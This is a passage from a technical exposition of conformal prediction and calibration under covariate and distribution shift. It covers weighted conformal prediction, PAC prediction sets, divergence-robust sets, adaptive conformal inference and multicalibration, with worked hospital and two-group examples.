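The new case's share is part of the total but never counts towards the required 1 − α, because its score is unknown. If all weights are equal, this share is 1/(n + 1), and the procedure reduces to the ordinary one. Multiplying all weights by the same constant leaves the shares unchanged, so we only need to know w(x) up to a constant factor.

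Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α on the target, for any model and any sample size, if the held-out cases are independent draws from the source, the new case is an independent draw from the target, overlap holds and P(Y|X) is unchanged.

For the proof, suppose we know the values of all n + 1 cases but not which case is new. Without shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the joint density of the cases with case i as the new one is the product of all n + 1 source densities, multiplied by w(xᵢ). Case i is therefore the new one with probability equal to its share in step 3. The new case's score is then a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities, so it is at most their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. The new case's score is unknown, so the procedure uses infinity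 in place of that score when it computes the quantile. This doesn't affect whether the new case is covered, because raising a score that is already above a quantile doesn't change the quantile.

The argument applies only when the target does not depend on the source sample. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses this condition and describes an extension for targets that do depend on the sample. A laboratory would need the extension if it fitted a model to its past experiments and then used the model to choose which molecules to test next.

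### An example with two groups

Suppose a model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for patients in group A, and between 0 and 3 for patients in group B. Group A makes up 90% of the source and 50% of the target, and the records show each patient's group. The weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B, so each source patient from B counts nine times as much as one from A.

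With unlimited source data, ordinary conformal prediction chooses the half-width t that solves 0.9t + 0.1(t/3) = 0.9, which is 0.964. The resulting intervals cover only 64% of target outcomes. Weighted conformal prediction solves 0.5 + 0.5(t/3) = 0.9 instead, which gives t = 2.4 and 90% coverage on the target.

| Method | Half-width in A | Half-width in B | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Coverage in the target |
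|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.964 | 0.964 | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| Weighted | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Separate threshold for each group | 0.9 | 2.7 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weighted intervals reach 90% by covering everyone in A and too few patients in B. Separate thresholds, like those for the age bands earlier, avoid this without requiring w(x). Their average half-width in the target is 1.8 instead of 2.4. Dividing each error by the typical error in its group before setting a single threshold has the same effect, because the scaled errors have the same distribution in both groups and a change in the mix of groups doesn't affect coverage.

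With many inputs, there is no such short list of groups, so the spread of the errors at each x has to be estimated. Methods that do this, or that give more weight to source cases close to the new one, can only approximate correct coverage at each input. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, trace the remaining error to three causes: an imperfectly estimated score, a finite held-out sample, and a threshold that is wrong for the given input even when the other two errors are negligible.

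### Effective sample size and infinite intervals

Reweighting makes a sample less informative, because a few cases end up with much of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

Take 100 held-out cases, 90 from A and 10 from B. With relative weights of 1 and 9, the formula gives 180²/900 = 36.

Coverage varies more from one held-out sample to the next when the held-out cases are weighted. Tibshirani and colleagues measured this on 1,503 records of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel. They split the data at random 5,000 times and resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift. The coverage of weighted conformal prediction under this shift varied more than the coverage of the ordinary method without shift. When they reduced the ordinary method's held-out sample to the effective sample size of the weighted one,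 the two distributions of coverage matched closely.

The match is not always so good. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) derives the variance of target coverage in large samples. For n held-out cases it is approximately

[α²K² + (1 − 2α)T] / n,

where K² is the average of w(x) over the target, and T is the same average with every covered case counted as zero. The effective sample size is roughly n/K². If misses are unrelated to the weights, T = αK² and the variance is what the effective sample size predicts. In the two-group example, however, every miss is in group B, where w(x) is 5, so T is 0.5 instead of 0.28. With 100 held-out cases, coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for a sample of 36 without shift. By this measure the 100 cases are worth only 21. The effective sample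 size is too optimistic here because the model's errors are largest exactly where source data are scarce.

Smaller samples can make the intervals useless, because the threshold is infinite whenever the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α. With ten held-out cases, nine from A and one from B, the relative weights add up to 18. A new patient from B adds 9 and so has a share of 9/27, or one third. This is more than the 10% allowed for a 90% interval, so the interval is infinite. A new patient from A has a share of 1/19 and gets a finite interval, with the largest of the ten errors as its half-width. Half of the target patients come from B and would therefore get intervals that contain every possible value. With the same proportions of A and B, finite intervals for B require at least 45 held-out cases, whereas ordinary 90% intervals require nine.

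These infinite intervals satisfy the guarantee because they always contain the outcome, but they can also raise average coverage far above the intended level. For ordinary conformal prediction without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues note that the weighted version has no comparable upper bound unless one restricts the weights.

### When w(x) has to be estimated

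In practice w(x) is rarely known. In the same wind-tunnel experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated it by training classifiers to separate source inputs from target inputs:

| Method, with a target of 90% | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary, shifted inputs | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true w(x) | 90.8% |
| Weighted, w(x) from logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Weighted, w(x) from random forests | 91.0% |

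This was an easy test. The data have only five inputs, and the researchers created the shift with a formula that logistic regression can represent exactly. They made the shifted data by resampling real cases according to their inputs, which left P(Y|X) unchanged. The random forest, a more flexible classifier, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, but some of its intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression. The controlled experiments discussed later include an audit of weighted conformal prediction on harder benchmarks.

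*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well, and the ratio is often high-dimensional. In the two-group example, suppose an analyst believes that group B makes up 40% of the target when it actually makes up 50%. The half-width falls from 2.4 to 2.25, and coverage to 87.5%. A general bound by Lei and Candès, which Pournaderi cites, limits the loss of coverage to half the average error in the weights. Here the bound is 10 percentage points, four times the actual loss.

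Knowledge of how the data are generated can make w(x) easier to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a person's ancestry Z, which affects thousands of genetic measurements X, which in turn affect life expectancy Y. If only the distribution of ancestry differs between source and target, the density ratio for Z and X together equals the ratio for Z alone, because the factor P(X|Z) cancels. The analyst can then estimate a ratio for one variable instead of thousands. Similarly, a second hospital could report only the percentage of its patients with a sensitive characteristic, and the first hospital could compute the weights from that number, if the other inputs have the same distribution given the characteristic at both hospitals.

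Another approach is to estimate two things and need only one of them to be right. Let m(x) be an estimate of the probability that a case with input x has a score of at most t. A doubly robust estimate of target coverage at threshold t is

average of m(X) over the target + average of w(X) × (1[score ≤ t] − m(X)) over the source.

If m is correct, the second term averages zero for any weights. If the weights are correct, the second term removes any error in m. For example, at a half-width of 2.4 the true coverage is 100% in A and 80% in B. An analyst who wrongly sets m to 60% for B gets a first term of 0.8, and with the correct weight of 5 the second term adds 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.1, giving the correct 90%. If the weight is also wrong, at 4 instead of 5, the estimate is 88%. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two mistakes, so it is small when both are moderate. Pournaderi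 reports that Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen use doubly robust constructions to obtain prediction sets under an unknown covariate shift, as do Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen. Both teams' guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that coverage approaches the intended level as the samples grow, but no particular sample size ensures it.

### Calibrated probabilities by reweighting

The same identity can recalibrate a classifier. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) sort cases into bins by predicted probability and replace the prediction in each bin with the weighted frequency of the outcome, Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ). The model in the earlier example predicts 20% for two kinds of patient with true risks of 10% and 30%. If the two kinds are equally common in the source but the high-risk kind makes up nine tenths of the target, high-risk patients get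 a weight of 1.8 and low-risk patients 0.2. The weighted frequency is then 28%, the correct average risk for patients with that prediction in the target.

Gupta and colleagues separate what is needed for the recalibration from what is needed for the weights. Their first result assumes that w(x) is known and lies between two positive limits, L and U. With B bins and n source cases, the error in every bin is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

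(U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α) / n),

where α is here the probability that the bound fails. The result makes no other assumption about P(X) or P(Y|X), except that P(Y|X) is unchanged, but the factor (U/L)² can be very large. If U/L is 9, as in the two-group example, the factor is 81, and offsetting it would take more than 6,000 times as many cases. This describes the bound, and actual errors may be much smaller. The lower limit L also excludes source inputs that never occur in the target, although an analyst could drop such cases beforehand.

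Their second result uses an estimate of w(x) instead of the true function. If the estimate's largest error over all inputs shrinks to zero as the unlabelled samples grow, the binned probabilities become calibrated in the limit, but there is no guarantee for a particular sample. Whether such an estimate exists depends on the input distributions. Gupta and colleagues argue that if even unlimited data cannot provide one, w(x) is probably too irregular for calibration to be possible without further assumptions.

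### Guarantees for one held-out sample

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over the held-out samples an analyst might have drawn, but a hospital has only one such sample. Pournaderi notes that even without shift, the intervals from about half of large samples cover less than the intended share of new cases. A stronger guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires coverage of at least 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of held-out samples.

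Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, achieve it by discarding data. If w(x) never exceeds a known limit b, they keep each held-out case with probability w(x)/b. The remaining cases are a labeled random sample from the target, so standard methods for data without shift apply. On average, 1/b of the cases remain. In the two-group example b is 5, and of 100 held-out cases the method keeps all 10 from B and about 10 from A. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these 20 cases are too few for a useful set, because intervals that miss 10% of the target would still cover all 20 about 12% of the time, more than the 5% that δ allows. The method needs at least 29 remaining cases, which takes about 145 held-out cases.

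Park and colleagues handle uncertain weights by taking an interval for each weight and protecting against the worst combination within these intervals. Valid intervals require assumptions about how smooth the input densities are. On nine shifts built from the image collections DomainNet and ImageNet, their method kept the error below the required 10%, while the existing methods they tested, including weighted conformal prediction, sometimes failed to. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, so we should expect some failures by this stricter standard.

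Pournaderi proves that weighted conformal prediction can also meet the PAC standard, without discarding cases, if one runs it at a higher level 1 − α + γ. The proof requires covariate shift, a known w(x) with a known upper limit b, and α of at most one half. For large n, the necessary increase is about

γ ≈ √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n), with σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)Λ,

where Λ is the largest value that T could take, namely α times the average of w(x) over the fraction α of the target where w(x) is highest. The exact formula has further terms that shrink faster and contains no unknown constants. If γ comes out at α or more, the method returns every possible value.

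Which method needs less data depends on the shift. In Pournaderi's main example, the source and target differ only in the share of one subgroup, which makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The largest weight is 21, so Park and colleagues' method keeps only about 5% of the held-out cases. But because the subgroup is so small, w(x) averages only 5.2 over the 5% of the target where it is highest. With α and δ both at 0.05, the formulas imply that Pournaderi's method needs about 670 held-out cases to give finite intervals, while Park and colleagues' method needs about 1,240. In the example with groups A and B, Pournaderi's method needs more, about 330 cases compared with 145. Half of that target has the largest weight, so averaging over the top 10% brings no advantage.

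There is a limit to what any method with a single threshold can achieve, even when it knows w(x). Pournaderi proves that, for large enough n, every such method has some distribution of scores for which coverage differs from 1 − α by at least

√(K²α(1 − α)/n) / (4√2)

with probability at least one quarter. Since n/K² approximates the effective sample size, part of the loss comes from the shift itself and not from the choice of method.

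The PAC guarantee also uses K² and Λ, averages that an analyst would normally have to estimate. Pournaderi shows how to estimate them from a separate sample of unlabelled source inputs, reserving part of δ for the estimation error. The guarantee then holds for finite samples, but w(x) and its upper limit must still be known, and the largest weight in a sample cannot be used in place of that limit. If w(x) is itself estimated, coverage may fall further short. The additional shortfall is at most the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the true share of target scores below the threshold and the share implied by the estimated weights. The size of this gap is unknown, but errors in the weights do not add to the shortfall if they are unrelated to the scores.

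### Matching averages and leaving cases out

Estimated ratios are least reliable where the source has few cases. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching instead of estimating the ratio directly. This method weights the source cases to bring the weighted averages of a large family of functions of x as close as possible to the target averages. An upper limit on the weights prevents a few cases from dominating.

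They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the held-out outcomes, coverage differs from 1 − α by no more than the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the remaining mismatch between the averages. The second is zero if functions in the chosen family can exactly represent how the distribution of scores depends on x, and grows as the representation gets worse. The third depends on the effective sample size:

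(5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size).

With δ = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 36, the third term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that term to 5 percentage points requires an effective sample size of about 15,500. The theorem is more useful for identifying sources of error than for certifying a model, especially since the second term cannot be computed from unlabelled data.

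For shifts without full overlap, a selective version of the method also chooses which target cases to keep, with a minimum fraction set by the analyst, and then computes new weights for those cases alone. The coverage statement applies only to the cases it keeps. If a model were trained at MSZ, which performs no heart surgery, the method would presumably have to leave out AUMC's heart surgery patients, and another method or a doctor would have to assess their risk. In tests on predicting molecular properties, Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that their approach reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods.

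### What unlabelled inputs cannot check

None of these methods uses a causal graph, but they all assume that P(Y|X) is unchanged, and we cannot check this using unlabelled target inputs. In the two-group example, suppose a new treatment makes outcomes in group B harder to predict, so that the model's errors there are spread between 0 and 6 in the target. The target inputs, the weights and the half-width of 2.4 do not change, but coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

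Laghuvarapu and colleagues defend the assumption for molecules by arguing that physical laws determine a molecule's properties, so the relation between a molecule and its properties should stay the same under comparable experimental conditions. This causal argument is harder to make for hospitals, which differ in their treatments, admission policies and definitions of outcomes.

Whether P(Y|X) is unchanged also depends on which inputs the records contain. Suppose the records do not show whether a patient belongs to A or B, and the remaining inputs have the same distribution in both groups. The source and target then have the same input distribution, so w(x) is 1 everywhere, and weighted conformal prediction reduces to the ordinary method and covers 64% of the target. The patients are the same as before, but without the group variable, the change in the mix of groups changes P(Y|X). Recording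 more variables does not always help. In the sepsis example, adding the test order to the inputs made P(Y|X) differ between the hospitals.

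## Guarantees from bounded shifts, later labels or many subgroups

A hospital that wants a guarantee for next year cannot rely on reweighting, because it has no inputs from next year and new treatments may change P(Y|X). Three other kinds of information can take the place of w(x):

| What the analyst has instead of w(x) | Must source and target overlap? | Must P(Y\|X) stay the same? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
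| A limit on the size of the shift | Depends on the measure of size | No | Lower guaranteed coverage or wider sets |
| The true outcome soon after each prediction | No | No | A guarantee only for the long-run average |
| A list of functions that w(x) might turn out to be | Yes | Yes | Enough labelled source data to check every function |

### A limit on total variation distance

The total variation distance d between source and target is the largest difference in the probability of any event, including the event that an interval misses the outcome. An interval that covers 90% of source cases therefore covers at least 90% − d of target cases, whether the shift affects P(X), P(Y|X) or both. Split conformal prediction has the same guarantee because its threshold depends only on source cases.

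In the earlier two-group example, group A's share falls from 90% in the source to 50% in the target. The distance is 0.4, so the guaranteed coverage is 50%, while the actual coverage is 64%.

Data collected over time may come from a slightly different distribution at every step, so there is no single source to compare with the target. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* handles this with weights that the analyst fixes in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. Each held-out case i gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The threshold then follows as in weighted conformal prediction. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, and let Rⁱ be the same list with the new case's score and score i swapped. Coverage is at least

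1 − α − Σ ṽᵢ d(R, Rⁱ), with ṽᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + vₙ + 1).

To see why, call a position in a list extreme if its score is above the list's weighted 1 − α quantile. Extreme positions hold at most a share α of the weight. No held-out case has more weight than the new one, so a missed new case would still be extreme if we swapped it into any position i. The swap changes the probability that position i is extreme by at most d(R, Rⁱ). Averaging over positions, weighted by their shares, shows that the probability of a miss is at most α plus the average distance.

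For independent cases, d(R, Rⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The factor of two appears because a swap changes two positions. This factor makes the theorem weak in the two-group example, where the simple argument for a single source gives a stronger guarantee. Both guarantees become stronger if we measure the distance between the score distributions instead, which is only 0.27 because errors below 1 are common in both groups.

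| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| Theorem, with 2d | 10% |
| Theorem, with 2d − d² | 26% |
| Single source, d = 0.4 | 50% |
| Single source, distance between scores = 0.27 | 63% |
| Actual coverage | 64% |

However, nobody can compute the distance between scores without target outcomes.

The theorem is more useful for slow drift. Suppose each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the distance, and each case has 0.99 times the weight of the next one. The loss of coverage is then at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the bound is 37 points when 100 cases have arrived since the change, and 5 points when 300 have. Weights that shrink faster reduce the influence of old data sooner, but they leave fewer effective cases. If each weight is 0.9 times the next, the held-out weights always add up to less than 9 times the new case's weight. The new case's share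 of the total weight then exceeds 10%, and every 90% interval is infinite.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* tests the 0.99 weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals 7% wider. Also giving recent cases more weight when fitting the model raised coverage to 89.3% and made the intervals 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. On shuffled records, which have no drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

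### Sets that are valid for every target within a radius

Instead of accepting lower coverage, an analyst can widen the sets until they cover 90% of every target within the limit. For total variation this takes a source coverage of 90% + d, which is impossible when d is 0.4. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences instead, which measure how far the ratio of target to source density departs from 1. For the chi-square version, the divergence is

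D = ½ × (average of (ratio − 1)² over the source).

Suppose that D is at most ρ. A set with source coverage β then has target coverage of at least

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. The worst target raises the density of every missed case by one factor and lowers the density of every covered case by another. To guarantee 90%, the method finds the β for which g(β) = 0.9 and uses the β quantile of the source scores as its threshold. The required β depends only on ρ and α, so the method works with any model.

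In the two-group example D is 0.89. An ordinary 90% interval again guarantees only 50% coverage, but this time raising source coverage to 99.5% fixes the shortfall. The resulting intervals have a half-width of 2.85, compared with 2.4 for an analyst who knows w(x), and cover 97.5% of the target. The method also needs more data. With Cauchois and colleagues' correction for finite samples, a finite interval requires 196 held-out cases, rather than the nine needed for an ordinary 90% interval.

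Both kinds of limit allow P(Y|X) to change, but not in the same ways. Suppose again that a new treatment spreads the errors in group B between 0 and 6 instead of 0 and 3. The total variation distance is still 0.4, because each kind of case in B is still at least as common in the target as in the source. The 50% guarantee still holds, and the ordinary interval actually covers 56% of target cases. But the chi-square divergence is now infinite, because errors above 3 never occur in the source. The target therefore lies outside every ball, and the interval with half-width 2.85 covers only 74% of target cases. All the divergences that Cauchois and colleagues allow require every range of scores in the target to occur in the source too.

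Other distances take account of how far the scores move. If a new instrument adds 0.01 to every error, the chi-square divergence can be infinite, but widening every interval by 0.01 on each side restores coverage. More generally, suppose we can pair target scores with source scores so that at most a fraction r of the pairs differ by more than s. Then the source's 1 − α + r quantile, plus s, covers at least 1 − α of the target scores. A limit on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance bounds r and s together. A limit W on the Wasserstein distance bounds the average difference within pairs, so r is at most W/s. For example, if W = 0.01 and s = 0.2, r is at most 5%, so the source's 95% quantile plus 0.2 covers at least 90% of the target scores.

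### Who supplies the radius?

An analyst cannot tell from source data how far an unseen target will be from the source, or detect a change in P(Y|X) from unlabelled target inputs. If the analyst assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged, those inputs may be enough to estimate w(x), in which case a radius is unnecessary.

Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius from variation within the source. They search the held-out data for the input regions with the worst coverage, considering only regions that contain at least a fraction δ of the cases, and raise the threshold until coverage in those regions reaches 1 − α. They then use the radius that corresponds to this threshold, because future data may shift towards the hardest cases seen so far. They call this method heuristic, and it cannot account for a shift unlike anything in the source.

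They tested it on new versions of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by closely following the original instructions. Even so, ordinary conformal sets covered about 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and about 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more images in both collections and were not much larger.

The guarantee also weakens gradually if the chosen radius is too small. In the two-group example, suppose the analyst chooses a radius of 0.2 when D is really 0.89. The formula then sets source coverage at about 98.3%. Target coverage is guaranteed to be at least 81% instead of 90%, and is actually about 91%.

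### Worst-case probabilities when the inputs shift

A classifier can also protect itself against the worst case when it chooses its probabilities. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, develop a method that treats prediction as a game. The predictor chooses probabilities to minimise its loss on the target, and an adversary chooses P(Y|X) to maximise that loss. The adversary's choice must reproduce certain averages in the source data, such as the average of each feature among positive cases. With logarithmic loss, the solution in the basic version has the form

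P(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x,y) / w(x)),

where φ lists the features and the data determine θ. For a yes-or-no outcome, this divides the log-odds by w(x). A case that would get a probability of 90% if w(x) were 1 gets 61% if w(x) is 5. Where the source has no data, the probability is 50%.

The expected loss on the target is then at most the average entropy of the predictions, if the true P(Y|X) satisfies the constraints. This bound does not guarantee calibration. If we treat heart surgery as a separate region, a model trained on MSZ's records would predict a 50% risk for AUMC's heart surgery patients, of whom 2.2% returned or died. The prediction reflects ignorance about these patients, and a doctor who read it as a frequency would greatly overestimate their risk.

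The method still needs w(x) and an unchanged P(Y|X), but it changes how far the model extrapolates. Liu and Ziebart note that with many inputs the basic version can be so cautious that its predictions are nearly uniform. They therefore let the analyst choose a third distribution of inputs, and assume that the source averages generalise to it. Choosing the source gives the cautious version, and choosing the target gives importance weighting. In their two-dimensional illustration, the loss fell as this distribution widened from the source, but rose again when it reached the target. Like the choice of radius, this choice depends on the analyst's view of the shift.

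### Correcting the level after each outcome

In some applications the true outcome arrives soon after the prediction. A forecast of tomorrow's share prices can be checked tomorrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the level at which conformal prediction runs. Their method keeps a working error level αₜ, which starts at the intended level α, and repeats three steps:

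1. Return the conformal set for coverage 1 − αₜ, based on past scores. If αₜ is below 0, return every possible value. If it is above 1, return the empty set.
2. Observe the outcome. Set errₜ = 1 if the set missed it and errₜ = 0 otherwise.
3. Update the level: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a fixed step size.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so αₜ has no net change when one case in ten is a miss.

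The proof needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T cases and rearranging gives

(average of errₜ) − α = (α₁ − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

The level can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Once it is below 0, the set contains everything, so the next case cannot be a miss and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the empty set must miss and the level falls. The difference between the miss rate and α is therefore at most

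(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

This holds for every sequence of inputs and outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. The model can also be refitted at any time. The argument requires neither overlap nor an unchanged P(Y|X).

For the values above, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 cases it still allows the miss rate to be 18 percentage points off, and it falls to 1 point only after 18,100 cases. With a larger step of 0.05, the bound would reach 1 point after 1,900 cases, but each miss would lower the level by 0.045.

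Sets that carry no information can satisfy the guarantee. A method that returns the set of all possible values nine times and the empty set the tenth time, over and over, has a miss rate of exactly 10%. Adaptive conformal inference can end up doing something similar if the model becomes so bad that every finite interval misses. The level falls below 0, and from then on the method returns all possible values about nine times in ten and a finite interval that misses the rest of the time, so its long-run coverage is still 90%.

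The method also can't prevent the first errors after a shift, because it widens its intervals only after misses. In the two-group example, suppose the mix of patients changes suddenly and the method continues to use the source scores. The right level for the new mix is 0.02, which gives the half-width of 2.4, but αₜ starts near 0.1. The first intervals after the change cover 64%. If every update equalled its average, coverage would take roughly 90 cases to reach 85%. By the formula above, moving the level from 0.1 to 0.02 in steps scaled by 0.005 takes 0.08/0.005 = 16 misses beyond the intended 10%. With γ = 0.05 the excess would be only 1.6 misses, but a single miss with αₜ at 0.02 would push it below 0 and make the next five intervals infinite.

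Delayed outcomes make this worse. The model for intensive care patients predicts what happens within seven days, so a hospital would discharge a week's worth of patients before learning whether the first one returned. The guarantee applies only to the sequence as a whole, so intervals that are too wide for other patients can offset misses among heart surgery patients.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with γ = 0.005. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, the fixed level failed to cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. Averaged over windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%.

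Guarantees over shorter periods need more assumptions. Gibbs and Candès also prove a bound on coverage at individual times, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that this bound assumes the size of the shift is known, a hidden Markov model generates the data, and the prediction model is never refitted. It considers none of these assumptions reasonable in practice. Its own method adapts to shifts of unknown size, but turning its bound into one on local coverage requires coverage to change smoothly with the level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) instead revises past residuals as new data arrive, with the aim of recovering faster. The update of αₜ and the long-run guarantee stay the same.

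### What a tight long-run guarantee costs when nothing shifts

Continual corrections also make some intervals too narrow or too wide when the data are stable. An ideal method, given the true distribution, would have exactly a 90% chance of covering each new case, but its number of misses would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 cases. Adaptive conformal inference keeps the number of misses within a fixed distance of its target, however long the sequence, so it has to narrow later intervals after too few misses and widen them after too many, even when the imbalance is due to chance.

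Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this cost is unavoidable. They require the miss rate after T cases to be within κT^(−β) of α for every possible sequence, where a larger β is a stricter requirement. They then measure how far the chance of covering the next case, given the past, is from 1 − α when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Added up over T cases, the smallest total deviation that any method can guarantee grows as

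T^max(1/2, β).

Ordinary split conformal prediction already has a total deviation of order √T, because it learns the threshold from data. Protection against arbitrary sequences therefore worsens the rate only when β exceeds one half. At β = 1, the strictness that a constant step size achieves, the average deviation per case no longer shrinks as data accumulate.

Shrinking the step size over time loosens the long-run guarantee and makes the threshold fluctuate less, but it does so inefficiently. At β = 1/2, the total deviation of adaptive conformal inference grows as T^0.75, although T^0.5 is possible. Gui and colleagues achieve T^0.5 by following split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the miss count is about to leave the permitted range. This suggests asking for a looser long-run guarantee than the constant step provides when an analyst suspects that data are usually stable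 but occasionally shift.

### Checking the errors against every candidate w(x)

An analyst without target data or later labels may still know what kinds of shift to expect, such as a change in the mix of ages or diagnoses. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) connects this problem to multicalibration, a technique from algorithmic fairness research that protects subgroups from miscalibrated predictions. The idea is to remove, before deployment, every error in the source that an expected shift could magnify.

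Let H be a list of candidate functions for w(x), and suppose that the predictor f satisfies |E_source[h(X)(Y − f(X))]| ≤ ε for every h in H. If the target's likelihood ratio w is in H, then

E_target[Y − f(X)] = E_source[w(X)(Y − f(X))],

so |E_target[Y − f(X)]| ≤ ε.

The first line is the importance-weighting identity, and the second is the condition on f. The average prediction is therefore nearly right on every target whose w(x) is on the list. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability. The same predictor works for all of these targets, so nobody has to know in advance which one will occur. But the first line holds only with overlap and an unchanged P(Y|X).

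The earlier model predicts 20% both for patients with a true risk of 10% and for those with a true risk of 30%. When the share of high-risk patients rises from half to nine tenths, the average of w(X)(Y − f(X)) over the source is 0.08, which equals the gap between the predicted 20% and the new true average of 28%. The model therefore fails the condition if H includes this w(x). A model that predicts each group's true risk satisfies the condition for every mix of the two groups.

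A list of groups also covers shifts to a target that consists only of one of those groups. For such a target, w(x) is h(x) divided by the group's share of the source, where h(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The bias there is therefore at most ε divided by that share. With ε = 0.005, the limit is 5 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the source, and half a percentage point for the whole source.

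If the true w(x) is not on the list and h is the closest function that is, the bias is at most ε plus the average of |w(X) − h(X)| over the source multiplied by the largest error of f(x) as an estimate of P(Y = 1|X = x). For example, an average gap of 0.1 and a largest error of 20 percentage points add 2 percentage points to this bound. Ye and Li (2026) prove more general bounds of this kind in *Multicalibration Boosting*. *HappyMap* (2023) describes the original result as showing that the predictor's accuracy is competitive with that of the best reweighting function in the list, even though reweighting would require target inputs.

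### From correct averages to calibration and coverage

A correct average does not guarantee calibration, because errors at different predicted risks can cancel. Calibration on the target also requires checking errors within each range of predictions, using functions such as w(x) × 1[f(x) is between 10% and 20%]. Multicalibration adds these checks to multiaccuracy, which uses functions of x alone. By the same two-line argument, the error summed over a bin is then at most ε on each matching target. A bin that holds a tenth of the target's cases can still be off by 10ε on average.

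Ye and Li study a procedure that reaches multicalibration by repeatedly correcting an existing model:

1. Use held-out data to fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that predicts the current errors from the inputs and the current predictions.
2. On validation data, measure how strongly this error model correlates with the actual errors.
3. If the correlation is below the tolerance, stop.
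4. Otherwise, move the predictions a small step in the direction that reduces the errors, and return to the first step.

If the simple models can find a large enough part of any remaining error, the procedure is proven to stop after a finite number of rounds and to produce a predictor that passes the check for every function that combinations of the simple models can represent. The number of cases needed grows with the complexity of the simple models and with one over the squared tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases.

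In Ye and Li's simulations, dividing the data into more groups and finer levels of prediction improved calibration but could slightly increase the squared error, and running too many rounds led to overfitting. A random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear model but larger biases within groups, so even accurate models needed the check. An error model that could only add a constant at each level of prediction, without group information, removed little of the bias.

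The same approach works for coverage if 1[interval covers Y] − 0.9 replaces Y − f(X) in the check. The two lines then show that coverage is within ε of 90% on every matching target. In the example with groups A and B, separate half-widths of 0.9 and 2.7 pass this check for both groups, so they cover 90% of any mix. An analyst worried about a shift in the mix doesn't need to choose a radius here, and the intervals are narrower on average than those from the divergence ball.

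But postponing the choice of target does not avoid the problem of rare cases. Checking a function w(x) requires estimating a weighted average from the source, and large weights reduce the effective sample size, as they do in weighted conformal prediction. A list that contained every function of x would require f(x) to be right at every input, which finite data can't ensure without further assumptions. So the list has to be short enough to check and still contain the shift that eventually occurs.

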